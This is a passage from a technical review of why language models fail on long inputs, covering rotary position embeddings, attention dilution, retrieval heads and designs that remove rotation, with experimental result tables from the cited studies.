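A model may find the relevant text and still give the wrong answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the evidence and the question in short problems that models usually solve. They separately asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than without filler.

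The filler in that test consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filler that the model could not attend to. The question still came 30,000 positions after the evidence, but every head could attend to exactly the same tokens as in the short version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
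|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables from a list | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

This experiment separates the effect of position from that of dilution more cleanly than any other on this question. The masked tokens received no attention weight and could not change the other tokens' hidden states, so the loss must come from the larger distances between the question and the evidence. In both models, rotation is the only part of the attention calculation that depends on those distances.

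But the test may exaggerate rotation's effect in normal use. In ordinary text, the positions between two distant tokens hold other tokens that a head can attend to. A gap of 30,000 empty positions is unlike anything in training, and heads that normally attend to recent text may behave unpredictably at the gap's edge. On the coding task, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible spaces, so the gap itself was probably part of the problem.

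In another version, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question and the rotation between the two was the same at every length. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points in Llama and 17 in Mistral with 30,000 spaces. Rotation between the evidence and the question can't explain this loss. The spaces may have taken attention away from the evidence, or changed the hidden states through the causal mask. Rotation might still have contributed indirectly by weakening the attention sink, since the first token was 30,000 positions away.

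Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance. The experiments support the more specific conclusion that length does harm both by increasing the distances between tokens and in at least one other way. Having the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt removes all these effects together. With this method, Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

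The closed models in the study were more robust. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every variable problem with 30,000 spaces, although they lost a few points on some other tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Attention spread over more tokens

Attention can also thin out as the number of tokens grows, as it did in Singh and colleagues' copying head. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. If at least m tokens score no more than Δ below the target, the target's weight is at most

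1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ)).

If 1,000 tokens score 5 points below the target, the target gets at most 13% of the attention weight. With 10,000 such tokens, it gets at most 1.5%. To guarantee the target 90% of the weight even if all the other tokens have the same score, its lead must be 9.1 points at 1,000 tokens and 14.0 at 128,000.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, show that this can happen without any positional encoding. In their simplified attention layer, each token has a similarity of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. They multiply these similarities by γ ln n, where n is the number of tokens. When

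γ = 1/(1 − ρ),

a token gives half its attention to itself and divides the other half among all the others. If γ is smaller, attention becomes almost uniform in long inputs and the tokens' vectors grow more alike. If it is larger, each token attends almost only to itself. Chen and colleagues argue that scores should therefore grow with the logarithm of the input length.

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a different rule, in which scores must grow in proportion to n^(2/(d−1)) for n tokens scattered randomly in d dimensions. With 128 dimensions, scores must grow by 8% between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens under this rule and by 70% under the logarithmic rule. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* traces such disagreements to different assumptions about how many competitors score close to the maximum. How much dilution occurs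 in a trained model therefore depends on its actual scores, which can't be derived from theory alone.

Bansal and colleagues tried to separate the effects of dilution and rotation in Qwen3 4B. They asked the model to find a bug in a code repository or an error in a log of bank transactions, with increasing amounts of surrounding text. They ran it normally and with rotation switched off in every head, without retraining, and measured its accuracy and the share of attention on the relevant text.

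| Task and length | Accuracy with rotation | Accuracy without | Attention with rotation | Attention without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 512 tokens | 50.0% | 47.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Code, 10,000 tokens | 10.0% | 3.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Bank log, 512 tokens | 36.0% | 34.0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Bank log, 9,560 tokens | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Attention on the target collapsed both with and without rotation, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of failure in these tasks. But a model trained with rotation may fail without it for a different reason, so this result doesn't establish a shared cause.

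It is also surprising that switching off all rotation hardly affected the model at 512 tokens, since Oka and colleagues severely damaged Llama 2 by stopping only the slowest-rotating quarter of its dimension pairs. The attention figures are hard to explain too, because they are averages over all heads and layers, and most heads don't retrieve anything while many give much of their weight to a sink. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much of the failure is due to dilution.

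Bansal and colleagues also tested a remedy that briefly trains the model on the input itself, changing only the matrices that produce queries. On the longest code inputs, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 20.2% and attention on the target from 0.12 to 0.35, but on the shortest, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.7%. The keys and values stayed fixed, so they must have contained useful information that the original queries did not retrieve. This doesn't show why, because new queries could compensate for either dilution or rotation.

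### Too few retrieval heads, or failing ones

Models rely on a small number of attention heads to find distant content. Shi and colleagues found that strong retrieval heads in Qwen3 4B were rare and mostly near the middle layers. Bayram showed that removing the slow coordinates of such heads can destroy retrieval. A model could therefore fail on long inputs because it developed too few of these heads in training, or because those heads stop working at long distances.

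No experiment has separated the effect of having too few retrieval heads from the effect of rotation. That would require comparing models with the same encoding but different numbers of retrieval heads. Removing heads from a trained model shows that the model needs them, but doesn't show that the intact model fails on long inputs because it has too few.

There is better evidence that rotation can make retrieval fail within the training length. Shi and colleagues compared their fully rotated 380-million-parameter model, trained on 2,048-token sequences, with an otherwise identical one that left the slowest 11 of its 32 pairs unrotated. On one needle test at about 2,000 tokens, the fully rotated model found the needle 47.4% of the time and the other found it every time. The fully rotated model did even worse at about 1,000 tokens, finding the needle 15.2% of the time, so distance alone doesn't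 explain its failures.

The difference was much smaller on six retrieval tasks based on real text, where average accuracy was 27.7% with full rotation and 30.2% without the slowest rotations. In these small models, rotation accounted for most of the failures on an artificial needle test but few of those on the real-text tasks.

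## What happens when rotation is removed from some frequencies, heads or layers?

If slow pairs mainly match content, a model trained without their rotation should perform just as well. It may even retrieve more reliably, as Shi and colleagues' small model did on an artificial needle test. If positional heads need only nearby tokens, the heads that search the whole input should not need rotation either. Researchers have tested both predictions by training models without rotation in some pairs, heads or layers. Most of these models are small, and many differ from standard models in other ways too.

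### Stopping the slowest pairs

Barbero and colleagues' variant, p-RoPE, keeps the fastest fraction p of the pairs and sets the other frequencies to zero. It is ordinary RoPE when p = 1 and NoPE when p = 0. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from the two training datasets.

| Rotation | Wiki | FlanV2 |
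|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Fastest quarter of pairs | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| All pairs, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |

As predicted, removing rotation from the slowest quarter of the dimension pairs did no harm. These pairs have periods of at least 6,283 tokens, so they include any band tied to the training length. The improvement over full rotation was about 0.5% on Wiki and almost zero on FlanV2, which is weak evidence that the change helps.

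The rest of the table fits the two-way division less well. Stopping the fastest quarter did not raise perplexity on Wiki, and raised it on FlanV2 by only about an eighth of the difference between full rotation and none, even though positional heads rely on those pairs. The fastest remaining pair turns 0.1 radians per token, so models can evidently find nearby tokens with slower pairs if they train that way from the start. Rotating only the fastest quarter, with periods below 63 tokens, gave 83% of the benefit of full rotation on Wiki, so most of rotation's benefit to perplexity seems to involve nearby tokens.

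Karypis and colleagues repeated the comparison with p = 0.75 in models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Perplexity improved slightly at every size except the smallest. At 217 million parameters it fell from 18.238 to 18.227, which is less than the difference they found between runs of the same design with different random seeds. They trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, over which the stopped pairs would have turned at most a third of a circle, so there was little rotation to remove.

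Barbero and colleagues also expected p-RoPE to help on longer inputs, because a content match in an unrotated pair is equally strong at any distance. They lacked the resources to test this and measured only perplexity.

### Withholding the training-length band

Models depend on a band of pairs with periods slightly longer than the training length, and this might be why they fail on longer inputs. If so, a model trained without those rotations should do better on such inputs. Shi and colleagues tested this directly.

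They compared their fully rotated 380-million-parameter model, trained on 2,048-token sequences, with two versions that rotate only some pairs. One rotates pairs 0 to 20 and the other rotates pairs 0 to 22, so these two differ only in whether they rotate the band, pairs 21 and 22. The table shows percentage accuracy on three single-needle RULER tests, which differ in their filler text and the form of the needle.

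| Pairs that rotate | Longest period (tokens) | Test 1, 2,000 tokens | Test 1, 4,000 | Test 2, 2,000 | Test 2, 4,000 | Test 3, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 47,100 | 77.8 | 0.2 | 47.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| 0 to 22 | 3,533 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| 0 to 20 | 1,987 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 83.2 | 26.6 |

Removing rotation from the pairs slower than the band helped within the training length but not beyond it. Removing it from the band as well raised accuracy at 4,000 tokens from 0.2% to 98.2% on the first test. Accuracy on commonsense questions was between 42.5% and 42.7% in all three models. The gain at 4,000 tokens is strong evidence that the band, rather than the slowest pairs, caused much of the failure at that length. The models with learned frequencies also support this. Training almost stopped their slowest pairs from rotating, but they still failed sharply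 past the training length because of one pair in the band's frequency range.

The success at 4,000 tokens was not consistent across other lengths. On a denser version of the second test, with 110 examples per length, the model without the band found the needle 99% of the time at 2,560 tokens but only 24% of the time at 3,072. Accuracy rose to 83% at 4,096 tokens, then fell to 15% at 5,120 and 11% at 8,192.

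Every rotating pair in this model completes a full circle within the training length, so no single pair can reach an unfamiliar angle, and unfamiliar angles in single pairs can't fully explain long-context failure. Diluted attention and unfamiliar hidden states don't easily explain the pattern either, since both should get worse as the input grows, but accuracy recovered at 4,096 tokens. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use combinations of pairs to locate tokens across the whole training length. Longer inputs would then produce new combinations of familiar angles. Accuracy dropped sharply where the slowest rotating pair had made about one and a half and two and a half turns, and recovered near two full turns. But accuracy was also low near four turns, so this pair alone does not explain the results.

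### Fast rotation in half of each head

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* approaches the problem from the collapse of the attention sink. The paper proposes that a model can handle longer inputs only if it meets two criteria:

- However long the input, queries and keys must keep some separation, so that unrelated tokens don't outscore the sink.
- Their separation must reach its lowest level within the training length, so that the model has learned to cope with it.

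Rotating only half of each head's coordinates, at the usual range of speeds, meets the first criterion but not the second, because the slow pairs keep drifting past the training length. Rotating every pair fast enough to complete a circle during training solves that problem, but it fails the first criterion because queries and keys eventually mix in every pair. The paper's design, RoPE-ID, combines the two approaches by leaving half of each head unrotated and rotating the other half with periods from 32 tokens to half the training length.

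The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of text, in 4,000-token inputs. The table gives average RULER scores, including those of the fully rotated model with YaRN and no further training.

| Design | 1B, 4,000 tokens | 1B, 16,000 | 3B, 4,000 | 3B, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | 39.7 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Half rotated | 43.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.0 |
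| Fast rotation only | 16.0 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 5.1 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID with sharpened attention | 39.2 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| Full rotation with YaRN | 40.2 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 40.1 |

Rotating half the coordinates gave the best scores within the training length, which supports the idea that unrotated coordinates make content matching easier. But the scores collapsed beyond that length, so having some unrotated coordinates is not enough to keep them high. The rotated coordinates still contribute to every attention score, and they can outweigh a good match in the unrotated half.

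The model with only fast rotation did badly even at 4,000 tokens, as expected if fast pairs can't match content at arbitrary distances. At 3 billion parameters, it still averaged 51.6% on three short commonsense tests, against 52.0% for full rotation, but such tests are poor at detecting damage to retrieval.

Both criteria seem to matter, since only RoPE-ID kept a useful score at 16,000 tokens without any adjustment for length. But its score halved in the larger model until the researchers sharpened its attention on long inputs. All its rotated pairs had completed at least two full rotations in training, so this drop probably came partly from attention spreading over more tokens.

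RoPE-ID's practical advantage is small. YaRN gave almost the same results on an ordinary model, although it required the input's final length in advance. On LongBench, a set of more realistic long-context tasks, RoPE-ID did better at 1 billion parameters and YaRN at 3 billion. The paper describes its two criteria as necessary but not sufficient.

RoPE-ID also lacks the fastest rotations of ordinary RoPE. Its fastest pair turns about 0.2 radians per token, so a previous-token head that used this pair alone would need about 24 times the usual amplitude to separate neighbouring tokens equally well. The model still matched full rotation on the commonsense tests. This result and that of the Gemma model without its fastest quarter of rotations suggest that rotations of 1 radian per token are convenient for positional heads but not essential.

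### Rotation in some layers or heads only

Another approach keeps rotation in some layers or heads and removes it from the rest. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) proposed a model whose rotated layers can attend only to nearby tokens, while its unrotated layers can attend to the whole input. They report that this design outperforms ordinary rotary transformers on both short and long tasks and is more efficient to train and run. In *SWAN*, Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues use a similar arrangement but increase the attention scores on long inputs. They also report strong performance on inputs longer than those used in training.

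These designs change both the encoding and how far some layers can attend. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, tested rotation more directly by also training hybrids whose layers could all attend to the full training length of 4,000 tokens. The hybrids had 376 million to 1 billion parameters and three rotated layers or heads for each unrotated one. They predicted text within the training length better than a fully rotated model, so removing some rotation can help even without a local window.

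On longer inputs, Liu and colleagues limited the rotated part to the latest 4,000 tokens and multiplied the unrotated scores by

ln n / ln L,

where n is the input length and L the training length. At 16 times the training length, this raises the scores by a third. The method clearly outperformed slowing the rotations with dynamic NTK. If rotation were only a hindrance at long range, more unrotated heads should have helped further. Instead, the 3:1 mixture usually did best, and a larger share of unrotated heads made extrapolation worse. Models apparently need many position-sensitive heads to support a few that search the whole input.

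Shi and colleagues ran the cleanest test of rotation in those global heads. They divided each layer into global heads, which had no rotation and could attend to the whole input, and local heads, which tracked order. The local heads used linear attention, which replaces stored keys and values with a fixed-size, gradually fading memory that each new token updates. They then restored rotation to the global heads and changed nothing else. In another version, they replaced the linear-attention heads with rotary heads limited to the last 128 tokens. All the models had about 380 million parameters and were trained at a length of 2,048 tokens. The needle scores in the table are averages over inputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and all figures are percentages.

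| Global heads | Local heads | Commonsense | Retrieval from real text | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | None | 42.3 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| Unrotated | Linear attention | 42.8 | 29.0 | 68.4 |
| Rotated | Linear attention | 42.6 | 23.7 | 22.4 |
| Unrotated | Rotary, 128 tokens | 42.1 | 29.3 | 89.9 |

Restoring rotation to the global heads removed most of the improvement on the needle test and all of it on real text. This supports the prediction that rotation can interfere with heads that search by content. The last row shows that rotation is still useful close to the query, where its angles stay within a small range.

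The benefits also appeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters. At twice the training length, an ordinary rotary transformer never found the needle in the second test, while the two head-wise designs found it about 99% of the time. With attention scores that grew with length, the version with rotary local heads still worked at up to 32,000 tokens, 16 times its training length. But strict locality made its perplexity and commonsense scores slightly worse than the rotary transformer's.

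The design's success depends on how the heads are distributed, not only on the absence of rotation. Mixing global and local heads evenly in every layer worked no better on the needle test than alternating whole layers. The average score rose from about 49% to 68% only when Shi and colleagues put fewer global heads in the early and late layers, following the distribution of retrieval heads in Qwen3 4B.

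Training on longer inputs can reverse the ranking of these hybrids. Models with short rotary windows had extrapolated better than models with linear attention, but they fell behind when Liu and colleagues continued training at 32,000 tokens. The researchers call this a short-context learning trap and found that larger windows reduced it.

### Repeating the same local angles

Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, propose P-RoPE, which restarts the position count every W tokens, so the model reuses the same W angles indefinitely. The rotated layers have an attention window of W tokens, and every fourth layer is global and unrotated. Despite its similar name, P-RoPE is unrelated to the method that stops slow pairs from rotating.

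Restarting the count gives some pairs of tokens the wrong relative angle. With a window of 256 tokens, a query at position 256 and a key at position 255 receive positions 0 and 255, so their rotations place the key 255 tokens ahead of the query instead of one behind. A second version avoids this by using only frequencies that complete a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, so restarting the count doesn't change the rotation.

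Huo and Li trained a small eight-layer model on 768-token inputs and tested it at 16,000 tokens. The model had to rank the correct passkey above seven others, so random guessing would score 12.5%. In English, the two periodic versions scored 99% and 100%, while the same model with ordinary RoPE scored 13%.

Unfamiliar angles can't explain this difference, because a 256-token window limits the relative distance to 255 tokens even with ordinary RoPE. Shi and colleagues used ordinary rotation in such windows, and their models worked at 16 times the training length. The poor baseline may therefore reflect rounding or an implementation detail. The results support combining local rotation with unrotated global layers, but they are weak evidence that the angles need to repeat.

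### Removing rotation after training

If models can learn order from the causal mask, they might need rotation only while they are learning. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with DroPE, a method that trains a model with RoPE, removes the rotation from every layer, and briefly continues training at the original length.

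Gelberg and colleagues first explain why training without rotation from the start works less well. If every token in an input is the same, all the keys in a NoPE model are identical, so every head spreads its attention evenly and every position produces the same output. Training on this input can't change the query or key matrices. Real text is close to this case at the start of training, when all token vectors are small and similar. They prove that attention then stays nearly uniform and that positional patterns can develop only slowly. RoPE gives even identical keys different angles, and they measured a stronger initial push towards heads that attend to the current or previous token.

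The experiments testing DroPE trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model used rotation for the first 14 billion tokens and trained without it for the rest. By the end, its perplexity matched that of the model trained with rotation throughout and was lower than that of the model trained without any. The table shows percentage accuracy on three harder needle tests at twice the training length.

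| Model | Several keys requested | One key among several | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Yang and colleagues' hybrid | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

All the models had the same amount of training, so the comparison is fair. It supports the idea that rotation speeds up learning but can hinder retrieval later. However, DroPE still missed more than half the needles. The hybrid did no better than NoPE, which contrasts with Yang and colleagues' results. The ranking of designs may depend on model size, training data and how the tests scale attention.

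Gelberg and colleagues also removed rotation from existing models. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM recovered more than 95% of its performance on short tasks within 5 billion tokens of extra training, less than 1% of its original training. On long needle tests, the converted model scored 74.9%, compared with 48.3% for the original with YaRN. For Llama 2 7B, removing rotation raised the average on three long-context tasks from 20.0 to 26.1, while the best method of slowing the rotations gave 21.9. These comparisons are less fair because only the converted models received extra training.

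The results are also hard to reconcile with those for the NoPE version of TinyLlama, which broke down at twice its training length because its positional vectors became unlike those in training. A model without rotation still depends on the causal mask for token order, so removing rotation doesn't guarantee that the model will handle longer inputs.

### What current models use

Among leading open models, GLM-5 and Llama 4 Scout use rotation only in part, and Kimi K3 does not use it. Many recent models also mix types of attention, according to Liu and colleagues. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 combine softmax attention with linear attention, Gemma 4 combines full attention with sliding windows, and DeepSeek-V4 combines attention layers that compress the input to different degrees. Mixing attention types does not necessarily involve removing rotation.

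The most relevant evidence from developers concerns two hybrid models, Kimi K3 and the earlier Jamba, which combine full-attention layers with recurrent ones. Liu and colleagues cite both as showing that the full-attention layers can work without rotation, and that removing it helps the models handle longer inputs. The recurrent layers in these models supply information about order, so the finding may not apply to a model that relies on attention alone. Hybrids also need less memory and computation on long inputs, so developers have a reason to adopt them even if rotation causes no problems.
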